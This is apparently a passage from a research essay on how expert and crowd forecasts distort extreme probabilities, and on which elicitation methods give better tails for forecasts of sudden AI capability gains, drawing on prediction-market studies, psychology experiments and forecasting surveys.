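A team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University collected about a million resolved forecasts from the four platforms and published its results in PNAS in October 2026. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language article *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) gives the exact count as 1,014,122, over ten years and twelve subject areas. Events with a stated probability of p% happened about p% of the time. The forecasts were calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that,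 mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from those that would not.

The team became more guarded between preprint and publication. In the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, they suggested that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, quoted in full in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), instead mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections.

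Good calibration across the whole scale does not guarantee good calibration at the bottom. If events given a 1% probability happen 3% of the time, the error is only two percentage points, which hardly shows on a chart running from 0 to 100%, but the true risk is three times the stated one. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), the platform's report on itself, gives an average calibration error of under one percentage point when forecasts are grouped into five-point bands. An error of one point matters little for a forecast of 50%, but for a forecast of 1% it means the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

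Hypermind's record is also short for this purpose, with 1,141 resolved markets over twelve years. Suppose 100 of them had stood at 1%, but such events really happen 3% of the time. There would still be about a one in five chance that at most one of the 100 events happened, which is what we would expect if the 1% forecasts were calibrated.

Evidence about the low end is scarce. The blog post *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?* sorted Metaculus forecasts into five-point bands and found that events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than predicted, while events with forecasts near 100% happened more often. However, a band from 0 to 5% groups 1% and 4% forecasts together.

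Prices in political markets show a similar pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket depends on the subject, the time left until the outcome and the size of the trades. Political prices were often too close to 50%, and on Kalshi this bias was stronger for large trades. The paper therefore advises against reading a raw price as a probability without considering its context.

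Errors like this grow in relative terms towards the extremes. Suppose the correct log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for an event) are always 1.3 times those implied by the price. An event priced at 50% then needs no correction. One priced at 5% has a true probability of about 2.1%, so the price is a little over twice the true probability. For an event priced at 1%, the true probability is about 0.25%, and the price is about four times as high. Someone who estimated the correction from events priced between 20% and 80% would have to assume that the same rule holds far outside that range.

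The errors on platforms seem to be the opposite of those in the laboratory. Individuals in the laboratory choose a value to match a small probability, and outcomes fall beyond that value much more often than they said. Platform crowds estimate the probability of a named unlikely event, and the limited evidence available suggests that such events happen somewhat less often than estimated. The form of the question may explain the difference, but platforms also pool many people's forecasts, let them revise and often pay them for being right. These studies don't separate the possible causes.

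The two findings suggest opposite corrections to forecasts of AI progress, even though both could apply to the same event. An expert's 95th percentile for next year's time horizon is probably too low, so a planner should raise it. A market's 5% probability for a named technological breakthrough may be too high, so a planner who followed the PNAS result would lower it. But the technology finding is an average over many kinds of question and many probabilities, so a planner has little reason to apply it to rare leaps in particular.

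### The 5th percentile and the 1st

Nearly all of the evidence on working experts concerns the 5th and 95th percentiles, because Cooke's panels usually gave those. It covers hundreds of specialists in dozens of fields. Their 90% ranges generally can't be trusted as stated, but a panel usually includes one or two people whose ranges can.

The same panels provide no direct test of 1st percentiles, and they included too few questions to test them well. The 6,508 assessments made after 2006 cover only about 630 separate questions, because every expert in a panel answers the same ones. If the percentiles were accurate, about 32 of the 630 answers would fall below the 5th percentile and about six below the 1st. Six such answers spread over 49 panels would be far too few to judge the 1st percentiles in any single field, let alone those of any single expert.

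Direct evidence on the 1st percentile comes mainly from laboratory experiments, many of which asked students general-knowledge questions. The errors were large, and asking for a more extreme percentile does not reliably produce a more extreme value. Alpert and Raiffa's results cast doubt on whether untrained people distinguish a 1st percentile from a 0.1th at all. Similarly, O'Hagan gives a miss rate of perhaps 35% for 95% ranges, which is within the 20 to 50% that Lichtenstein and colleagues reported for ranges that should have missed only 2% of the time.

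The platforms have enough questions to test forecasts of 1%, but those forecasts come from crowds and markets, often shortly before the outcome. They don't show whether one person's 1% forecast of a leap in AI capability two years away means anything different from a 3% forecast.

### From almanacs and rivers to AI

Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that people's scores on almanac questions don't predict their scores in their own field. The experiments with students therefore can't provide a correction factor for AI forecasts. Harvard students in the 1960s needed their ranges widened by a factor of 2.4, but that is no reason to widen an AI researcher's range by the same amount. The experiments do show that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they have had no practice or feedback, and most people who forecast sudden jumps in AI have had neither.

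Evidence from fields such as hydrology and volcanology is closer to the AI case, because the experts are specialists and the stakes are real. But a hydrologist who judges the 1st percentile of a river's yearly flow may have decades of measurements of that river, and next year's flow will depend on much the same rainfall and terrain. An AI forecaster has one clear example of a large jump since GPT-4, and must also consider causes that have never operated before, such as AI doing most of the research on its successors. If specialists with long records and familiar processes give ranges that are too narrow, AI forecasters have little reason to expect to do better, though the evidence from rivers can't show how much worse they might do.

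Cooke and Goossens say that expert judgment can be checked only where relevant measurements exist. The people commissioning a study must also decide whether doing well on the seed questions, whose answers can be checked, is a good sign for the questions they care about. Where no suitable seed questions exist, Cooke and Goossens advise giving up the aim of a scientifically validated answer and settling for something weaker, such as a survey of expert opinion. AI has plenty of possible seed questions about ordinary progress, such as the next model's score on a benchmark. Doing well on those shows skill at predicting the trend. It is much less certain that this skill extends to breaks in the trend, and there have been too few breaks to find out.

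Errors about AI are also less likely to cancel out. Calibration measures the average over many questions, and a student who misjudges egg production may do better on the next one. A planner preparing for a dangerous capability faces one outcome, and most forecasters would be surprised by it together because they rely on the same benchmarks and trend lines. Even experts who are calibrated over a career can all be wrong about the jump the planner is preparing for.

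Many older forecasts of new technology, which might otherwise offer the closest comparison, are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into long-range forecasting, gives the example of a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Whether that prediction came true depends on how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. A 1st percentile for the arrival of AI that can "automate research" would have the same problem, because two people could agree on what the AI did but disagree about whether the forecast had failed.

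## Why are stated extremes pulled toward the middle?

People underrate extreme outcomes when they give ranges, but tend to overrate an unlikely event once someone names it. Both errors are compression, the pull of judgments toward the middle of a scale. They seem to contradict each other because a range is stated in values of the quantity being forecast, while a named event is given a probability.

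When forecasters estimate a percentile, they give a value for a fixed probability, such as the time horizon that AI has only a 1% chance of exceeding. A pull toward the middle makes that value less extreme, so the tail looks thinner than it is. When they instead estimate the probability of a named event, such as AI exceeding a time horizon of 40,000 hours, the pull is toward 50%, which makes the tail look fatter.

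*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which people estimated quantities such as the number of dots flashed on a screen. People who produced their own range made it far too narrow. When people were instead given a range, such as 23 to 25 dots, and judged the chance that it contained the true number, they showed little or no overconfidence and only slightly avoided very high and very low probabilities.

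A forecast of the longest AI time horizon two years from now can show how far each mechanism might move an estimate. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported, the time horizon would double six and two-thirds times in two years, from a 40-hour week to about 4,100 hours, or two years of full-time work. Suppose that a forecaster, on full reflection, takes this as the median, expects the number of doublings to follow a bell curve, and gives ten or more doublings a 1% chance. Their considered 99th percentile is then about 41,000 hours. These figures are only illustrative, and Cotra wonders whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down once tasks take several weeks of work.

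### Choosing a value

The oldest explanation for narrow ranges is anchoring and adjustment. People start from a number they already have in mind, such as their best guess or a trend line on a chart, and adjust too little. O'Hagan tested the effect of a starting number in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. He told people on his training courses that 18.8 million people in England and Wales had given an answer other than "Christian" to the 2011 census question on religion. He then asked them how probable it was that more than 8 million of these were Muslims, and that more than 2 million were. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average for both figures, and this pattern held in all ten courses with one exception.

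If the AI forecaster starts from the median and moves only 60% of the way to ten doublings, they stop at eight and two-thirds, and the stated 99th percentile falls from 41,000 hours to 16,000. An older, slower trend line would lower it further, while an alarming figure in the question could raise it.

Cotra's forecast for 2026, which she soon thought was far too low, may be an example of anchoring. The long-run trend implied a year-end time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, and she set her median not far above that. But a careful forecaster should also start from a trend and adjust it, so one forecast isn't enough to distinguish anchoring from good practice.

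Anchoring doesn't explain all of the evidence. Everyone in O'Hagan's taxi exercise saw the same 33-minute estimate, which might explain bounds that were too low. But it doesn't explain why people gave about the same bound for "95%" as for "almost sure", or why people judge ready-made ranges so well, since the numbers in those ranges could also serve as anchors. O'Hagan suggests that experts may also narrow their ranges to look knowledgeable, or apply shortcuts from routine work to a question that isn't routine. Experts who fear the consequences of being wrong may instead give ranges that are too wide.

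In Zhu and colleagues' model, the brain cannot inspect a whole probability distribution, so it draws a few examples of what might be true. To produce a range, a person uses the spread of those examples, but so few examples seldom include the tails. Earlier psychologists called someone who reasons this way a "naïve intuitive statistician", because the person treats a small sample as if it showed the full spread.

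The size of the error follows from counting. Suppose that a person's beliefs are well calibrated and that they think of n independent examples. The true value is then equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps: below the lowest example, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Only two of these gaps lie outside the range of the examples, so

P(true value outside the range) = 2 / (n + 1)

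With five examples, the true value falls outside the range they span one time in three. Someone who offered this as a 98% range would miss about as often as Alpert and Raiffa's students did before they had any feedback. The match is weak evidence, because the miss rate would be 40% with four examples and 29% with six. A true 98% range would require 99 examples. The account also explains why people barely change their answers when asked for a more extreme percentile, since they have already used their most extreme example.

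For the AI question, the highest of five imagined outcomes would average eight and a third doublings, which puts the stated 99th percentile at about 13,000 hours. The real error could be larger because, in Zhu and colleagues' model, each imagined outcome tends to resemble the one before, so five of them span a narrower range than five independent ones would.

This account assumes that the beliefs behind the examples are sound, which may not be true for AI. A forecaster who has never considered that AI might take over most AI research won't find that outcome by thinking of more examples based on the same beliefs. Memory is also selective. O'Hagan points out that people recall plane crashes more easily than car crashes because plane crashes make the news. After a startling model release, outcomes with fast progress may come to mind too easily, which could make the forecaster's upper percentile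 too high.

Anchoring and small samples can distort almost any forecast. Forecasts of quantities that compound are also subject to exponential growth bias, the tendency to extend such quantities in something close to a straight line. Participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses formed almost a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

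This bias cuts off the fast tail in particular, because the error grows with the number of doublings. The table shows an extreme case, in which the forecaster adds 40 hours each time the time horizon should have doubled.

| Doublings in two years | Time horizon with compounding | Time horizon on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 3⅓ (1st percentile) | 400 hours | 170 hours |
| 6⅔ (median) | 4,100 hours | 310 hours |
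| 10 (99th percentile) | 41,000 hours | 440 hours |

The straight line is too low by a factor of just over 2 at the slow end and more than 90 at the fast end. The forecaster's 99th percentile should be 10 times the median, but it comes out at less than 1.5 times the median.

People may also estimate a smaller difference between fast and slow growth than their own forecasts imply. In an experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants estimated case numbers under fast and slow growth, and how many cases the slower growth would prevent. Among those who were asked the prevention question first, 66% with one wording and 76% with another gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two estimates.

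METR compared several curves for the time horizon of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line. AI forecasters usually know this and work with doubling times, so they may avoid most of the error of assuming linear growth. But mathematical training alone may not prevent this error. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a literature review, cites studies that found exponential growth bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

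### Choosing a probability

When the question asks for a probability, random error can be enough to produce a bias. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, assume that people judge how likely an event is by counting how many of their memories contain it. They misread each memory with a small probability d, either missing an event that was there or counting one that wasn't. If the event is in a share p of the memories, the average estimate is

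p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

People have many more memories in which a rare event didn't happen than memories in which it did, so most misreadings add to the count. If the chance of misreading a memory is 5% (d = 0.05), people would report a true probability of 1% as 5.9% on average. Errors in the two directions cancel out only when the true probability is 50%.

The AI forecaster would therefore answer 5.9% on average, instead of 1%, when asked for the chance of exceeding 41,000 hours. Its average answer never drops below 5%, however high the level, so an interviewer who kept raising the level until the average answer reached 1% would never find the 99th percentile.

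The same forecaster can thus give contradictory answers. After thinking of five examples, they name 13,000 hours as the level that AI has a 1% chance of exceeding. They then say AI has a 5.9% chance of exceeding 41,000 hours, which can't be more likely than exceeding 13,000. On their considered view, the chance of exceeding 13,000 hours is about 12%, so their first answer understates that risk twelvefold. Their second answer overstates the risk at 41,000 hours almost sixfold.

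Naming an event may itself add to the difference. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 experts gave probabilities for catastrophes. A later post on the institute's plans, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023), describes a "Heisenberg effect" in which people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The post presents this as a long-known problem, not as a finding of the tournament.

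Costello and Watts tested their model by combining judgments so that the errors should cancel. For any two events A and B, probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Misreading adds the same d to each of the four estimates, but two estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the d's cancel. In data from two experiments, the individual estimates were biased but the combination averaged close to zero. This is hard to explain if people use rules of thumb that ignore probability theory, because the separate biases would have to be exactly the right size to cancel.

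The model also explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. If people judge n mutually exclusive events separately, the total exceeds their estimate for the combined event by (n − 1)d on average. Suppose an interviewer lists four mutually exclusive ways for AI to pass 41,000 hours and adds up the answers. With d = 0.05, the sum would on average be 15 percentage points higher than the answer to a single question about passing that level. Tversky and Koehler had earlier suggested that listing the parts draws attention to them, but their explanation needed an extra rule to account for why people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%. The noise model predicts this without an extra rule.

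Zhu and colleagues derive the same straight-line formula from a different model. In their model, a person thinks of a few examples and blends the proportion that contain the event with a neutral starting assumption, so even someone who finds the event in none of them gives it a probability above zero. With 18 examples and a starting assumption that every probability is equally plausible, the average estimate is (18p + 1)/20, the same as the noise formula with d = 0.05. With only five examples, the average estimate for a true probability of 1% is 15%.

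Average answers therefore can't show which account is right, but the scatter around them might. The scatter is the same for every event in the original noise model, while in the sampling model it is widest for events near 50% and narrows towards the extremes, and the starting assumption shrinks it further. Zhu and colleagues cite four experiments that found this shrinkage.

Overstating a rare event can also be a sensible precaution. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) points out that the relative error in an estimated frequency grows as the event gets rarer. If an event has a 1% probability, 100 observations have a 37% chance of including no occurrences and an 8% chance of including at least three. Someone who relies on such a record may raise their estimate in case it missed something. A planner who then adds a safety margin may count the same uncertainty twice.

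### Small probabilities on a log-odds scale

Some researchers describe the distortion with log-odds instead of a straight line. In the formula that *Dissecting Bayes* uses, the log-odds of the reported probability r are a weighted average of the log-odds of the true probability p and of a fixed point p₀:

log-odds(r) = γ × log-odds(p) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

A γ below 1 pulls every answer toward the fixed point. Participants in that study saw samples of 5 or 30 points and estimated the probability of marked intervals. They overestimated the probability of small and medium-sized intervals.

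The two formulas can give similar results in the middle of the scale but differ at the extremes. The table uses d = 0.05 for the noise model, and γ = 0.7 with a fixed point of 50% for log-odds compression.

| True probability | Average report under the noise model | Report under log-odds compression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 23% | 27% |

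Under the noise model, the answers for considered probabilities of 0.1% and 1% are almost indistinguishable. Under log-odds compression, they stay about fivefold apart, so they still carry information about the tail. The forecaster would say "1%" for a level whose considered probability is only 0.14%, which moves the stated 99th percentile up to about 79,000 hours, nearly double the considered value.

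The log-odds formula describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. One possible cause is the limited range of the nervous system. *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes that the frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude, which may be too wide a range for neurons to represent on a fixed scale. The eye faces a similar problem and adapts to the light, so a sign that dazzles at night looks dim by day. If judgments of frequency adapt too, a person's answer to a question about a 1% risk could depend on what they have just been judging.

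People also differ in how they distort frequencies. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 people reported frequencies they had just seen. Most overstated small frequencies and understated large ones, but a few did the reverse. Both studies tested how people perceive things on a screen, so their values of γ may not carry over to beliefs about future AI.

### The effect of the categories on offer

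Surveys often divide outcomes into categories and ask for the probability of each. People tend to spread the total too evenly, so their answers depend on how the survey divides the outcomes, an effect called partition dependence. O'Hagan asked participants in one course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average. Those who saw the same outcomes split into "50 to 59" and "less than 50" gave the two a total of 10.4%. His sample was small, but an earlier experiment on why a car might fail to start found a similar effect.

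A question's wording can suggest categories that affect the probabilities people give. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. People gave higher probabilities with the two-outcome wording. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in most of the probability questions. The effect was inconsistent in one of those questions and in a study where people chose between bets. Wording therefore seems to affect stated probabilities more reliably than it affects choices.

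The effect on the AI forecast depends on the survey's categories. Suppose each answer is 80% the forecaster's own belief and 20% an even spread across the categories. If the highest of six categories is "over 41,000 hours" and the forecaster believes it has a 1% chance, the answer will be 4.1%. Splitting that category in two raises the total to 6.5%. Both answers push the 99th percentile up. But if the highest of six categories is "over 1,000 hours" and the forecaster believes it has a 92% chance, the answer falls to about 77%. Fast outcomes then look less likely, and the survey can't locate the 99th percentile, which lies somewhere above 1,000 hours.

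Zhu and colleagues predict that the pull toward the middle is stronger when people know less about the subject, and they cite experiments that support the prediction. The pull should therefore be especially strong in forecasts of sudden AI progress.

### Which errors have a remedy

Exponential growth bias has the most direct remedy. If forecasters state their uncertainty as a doubling time, a calculator can do the compounding. Partition dependence is harder to remove because no set of categories is neutral, but an organiser can try several sets and see how much the answers change. Anchoring is a reason to ask about the extremes before showing a trend or asking for a best guess, but it is no guide to how much to adjust an answer already given.

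If the small-sample account is right, asking people to think of more cases or to judge ready-made ranges should help. In principle, their stated extremes could also be corrected afterwards. If a forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve and they used five examples, multiplying the distance between their median and their stated 99th percentile, measured in doublings, by two would restore the considered value on average. But nobody knows how many examples a forecaster used, and Zhu and colleagues note that the right correction depends on the shape of the distribution, which is itself uncertain in the tail of a forecast of AI progress.

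An analyst could reverse log-odds compression for a forecaster with enough resolved forecasts to estimate their γ. A reported 3.9% would correspond to about 0.5% if γ is 0.6, 1% if it is 0.7, and 1.8% if it is 0.8.

The noise model is much less helpful. Averaging many people's answers removes their scatter but leaves the bias, because everyone's errors push a small probability in the same direction. Reversing the formula requires knowing d more exactly than is plausible. If the average answer is 5.9%, the true probability is 1% when d is 0.05, but 2.1% when d is 0.04 and 0.4% when d is 0.055. At d = 0.06, the formula gives a probability below zero.

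## Which ways of asking give better tails?

Correcting a distorted forecast afterwards requires numbers that nobody has, such as how often a forecaster misreads their own memory. Many researchers have instead tried to improve the questions, by changing their order, the form of the answer, or what people think about before answering. Nobody knows which of the leading methods is the most accurate. As O'Hagan points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, a fair comparison would need many experts, randomly assigned to different methods, to answer questions in their own field, and the true answers would have to become known later. Most existing studies test one part of a method at a time, often on people who aren't experts.

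### Limits before the best guess

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which O'Hagan developed with Jeremy Oakley, experts start with the extremes. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that they would be very surprised if the true value fell outside. The facilitator then asks them to imagine someone reporting a true value just beyond one of the limits. Experts keep the limit if their first thought is that the report must be mistaken, and move it outwards if they can believe the report. The facilitator also points out the lowest and highest limits that anyone in the group gave, and the experts reconsider their own. They then give a median and quartiles, the values that divide the possible outcomes into four equally likely parts.

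Asking for the limits first keeps the best guess from anchoring them. The limits could anchor the median, but they pull it in opposite directions, and O'Hagan expects the two effects to roughly cancel.

The order may matter less than this reasoning suggests. In eight of nine statistical tests, *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* found no significant overall benefit from building a range before giving a best guess. The order also didn't affect how well calibrated the ranges were. SHELF also has experts argue against their own limits, which could help even if the order doesn't.

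SHELF uses the limits to get experts thinking widely, and O'Hagan says it isn't important whether an expert has 95%, 99% or "almost sure" in mind. The facilitator fits a curve to the median and quartiles, normally without using the limits. This is awkward for someone who needs a 1st percentile, because two experts with the same quartiles can end up with the same 1st percentile even if one set a far more extreme limit.

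Analysts don't usually ask for 1st and 99th percentiles because people struggle to think of events to compare them with, according to *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. People do much better with proportions and medians. In a 1961 experiment described in the guide, Shuford showed an audience grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds and asked what proportion was red. The average estimate was usually within 5% of the truth, though the guide acknowledges that an expert making a forecast has no grid to look at.

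Dstl's method returns to the tails at the end, when the facilitator shows the expert the 5th and 95th percentiles of the fitted curve and asks why the true value is unlikely to be so low or so high. The expert can then change the earlier answers. This step asks the expert to judge a range instead of producing one, and people are better at judging ranges they are given.

The guide also recommends that the facilitator ask for the most likely value instead of the median, to avoid confusing experts. This shortcut would distort AI forecasts. The two values are the same on a symmetrical curve, but forecasts of anything that compounds are usually lopsided. In the earlier illustrative forecast of the time horizon two years from now, the median was 4,100 hours, but the most likely value was only about 1,500. A facilitator who recorded 1,500 as the median would lower the whole forecast by nearly one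 and a half doublings.

The IDEA protocol, in which experts answer, discuss and then answer again, uses a four-step question that also starts at the extremes. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. They don't have to find a range that matches a percentage chosen by someone else. In the research that introduced it, the question reduced overconfidence in experts' ranges.

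Experts give ranges at different confidence levels, and an analyst has to convert them to a common one. Suppose an expert forecasts next year's gain on the ECI, with a best guess of 15 points and a 70% range of 8 to 22. The usual conversion in IDEA stretches the range in proportion to the confidence level, so a 98% range would be 98/70, or 1.4, times as wide. That puts the 99th percentile at about 25 points. If the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the range must be 2.2 times as wide, and the 99th percentile is about 31. Proportional stretching does little harm when converting a 70% range to an 80% one, but at the 99th percentile the choice of conversion changes the answer by 6 points, or about five months of progress at the recent pace.

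### Filling in the whole range

Another approach divides the possible outcomes into bins and asks for the probability of each. In SHELF's optional version, the roulette method, an expert distributes counters over about ten bins. An expert who puts one counter in the first bin and three in the second considers the second three times as likely. Experts find this easy, but O'Hagan warns that they may arrange the counters into a pleasing shape without thinking hard about the probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that asking medical specialists to mark several probabilities on a single line, labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, seemed to produce a similar bias towards "aesthetically distributed marks".

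SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates) is a method designed to correct overprecision. People assign probabilities to bins that cover every possible value, and a computer works out the range that holds, say, 90% of the total. Haran, Moore and Morewedge introduced the method in 2010 and found that these ranges contained the true value more often than ranges people stated directly. One reason may be that people have to consider every bin, including those they would otherwise ignore.

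Part of the improvement could also come from one bias offsetting another. Partition dependence widens distributions that are too narrow, which may bring a 90% range closer to the right width, but the 1% tail still depends on how many bins the organiser drew.

A bad choice of bins can also hide the tail completely. In January 2025, traders could bet on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* market. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI had recently reported a score of about 25% on it.

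| Best score by the end of 2025 | Market's probability |
|---|---|
| 2–5% | 0.6% |
| 5–10% | 0.5% |
| 10–20% | 0.7% |
| 20–30% | 9% |
| 30–100% | 89% |

These prices put the 11th percentile at a score of 30%. The median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile were all between 30% and 100%, but the prices didn't show where, because a trader who expected a score of 35% would have bought the same contract as one who expected 95%.

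Manifold then opened a second market with finer bins. It said that starting with 20 bins would spread traders' money too thinly, and that it would draw up new bins for any market in which AI exceeded expectations. This is reasonable for a market, but it means that the bins are most likely to fail after a jump, and the fast tail is missing until someone notices the problem.

### Values at fixed probabilities, or probabilities at fixed values

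A question that asks for the 95th percentile has no top bin to fill up. Such questions also make it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. The researchers recruited 1,147 people online and gave them a series of surveys, five of which contained forecasting questions. One question was about the price of a US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the quantile format, people gave the values they thought the price had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five bins, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95".

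Everyone answered the same two sets of six questions in the first and last of the five surveys, with the formats swapped. People's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at .58 for quantile forecasts and .26 for probability forecasts. Similarly, their accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in their accuracy on the first and last surveys in the quantile format, and 17% in the probability format.

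Simulations suggested that the bins caused part of the difference. When the outcome is close to what people expected, nearly everyone has put a lot of probability in the right bin, so scores barely differ between skilled and unskilled forecasters. When the outcome is extreme, the only people who get a perfect score are poor forecasters who bet heavily on an extreme bin and were lucky. An organiser who used probability questions to find people with good judgment about jumps could easily pick reckless forecasters instead.

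The quantile format confused more people, however. Some people's five values fell from the 5th percentile to the 95th when they should have risen. Other people's values rose and then fell like a bell curve, perhaps because they had entered how likely they thought each outcome was. The abstract of the later preprint, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, also reports more errors and signs of misunderstanding in this format. A website can catch such answers by rejecting a 95th percentile lower than the median, but the person may still not understand the corrected version.

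A correlation of .58 means that people who were relatively accurate tended to stay that way. It doesn't show that 5% of outcomes fell below their 5th percentiles, and nobody in the study gave a 1st percentile. The result is a good reason to use quantile questions when choosing forecasters, but a much weaker reason to trust the tails they give.

In forecasts of AI, the two formats have produced different answers to what should be the same question. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will reach various milestones. It asks some for the number of years until a milestone has a given chance, such as 10% or 50%, of having been reached, and others for the chance that it will have been reached within a given number of years. Researchers asked about fixed years have tended to give answers that imply later dates.

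Compression toward 50% can't explain this alone, because it would raise the probabilities for early dates and lower those for late dates but leave the median date unchanged. Another possible explanation is that someone asked for a date has to start by assuming the milestone arrives, whereas someone asked for a probability can start by doubting it. This is speculation, and the survey can't show which group was closer to the truth.

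The description of a milestone can matter even more than the format. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The forecast didn't reach 50% for machines that could fully automate every occupation until 2116. The two milestones aren't identical, but it is hard to see why they would be nearly seventy years apart.

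There is a good case for asking each person both value questions and probability questions. Value questions tend to make the tail too thin and probability questions tend to make it too fat, so a person's considered view may often lie between the two answers. An organiser who uses only one format won't find out that the other would have given a different answer.

### Lotteries and known risks

A facilitator can help someone who has no feeling for a 1% chance by offering them a choice between two bets. One pays £100 if AI passes a certain level by a certain date. The other pays £100 if they draw a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. The facilitator changes the number of red balls until the person doesn't care which bet they get. If that happens with three red balls, the person's probability is 3%. This lets them see what a small probability looks like without having to name a number.

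The medical specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* had various difficulties with lotteries. They also tried imagining 100 patients with oesophageal cancer and certain other characteristics, and estimating how many would show a particular symptom. The disease is rare in the Netherlands, and the specialists found it very hard, if not impossible, to picture so many patients. Someone forecasting AI capabilities would have to picture 100 versions of the next two years without having seen any of them.

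The facilitator can use a real risk instead of a bag of balls. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, demonstrated this in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000. She changed her answer to one in 70,000, reasoning that stings probably kill more people than lightning does. The correct figure is around one in 50,000.

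That is one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether comparisons help on average. An early experiment with a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate forecasts of low-probability events. A risk ladder is a list of comparison risks arranged from common to rare. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* notes that researchers had previously studied ladders only as a way to tell people about risks, not to find out what people believe.

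One weakness of comparisons with lightning is that statisticians count lightning deaths every year but have no such record for leaps in AI capability. Rodriguez could also reason about stings and lightning together, because both kill people outdoors and both have become easier to treat or avoid. A forecaster can use the rate of lightning deaths to understand what one in 300,000 means, but can't learn anything about AI from it.

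### Percentages and odds

A survey that accompanied the institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks gives the most striking evidence that the format matters. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. It then asked the same group again, this time having them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". It also gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

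| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Public, as a percentage | Public, as 1 in X with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's first answers were close to those of the specialists. The public's second answer for extinction caused by AI was 600,000 times lower than their first, although AI had not changed between the two answers.

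The second survey changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the odds format and how much from the examples. The examples probably mattered a good deal. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger suggests that these people may be badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to convey that the risk was very low.

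Asking for odds instead of a percentage may change the answer. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that the same risk seems larger as "1 in X" than as a percentage, by about 30 percentage points on the study's measure of perceived risk. If 1 in 100 sounds more alarming than 1%, a person who wants to express "very unlikely" will state a lower probability when answering in odds. The smallest risk tested was 0.1%, and the difference may shrink for rarer events. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people who estimated how many slopes or days out of 100 would have an avalanche gave lower figures, in some cases, than people who estimated a percentage. The study's slider moved in whole numbers, so nobody could give an answer between 0 and 1%.

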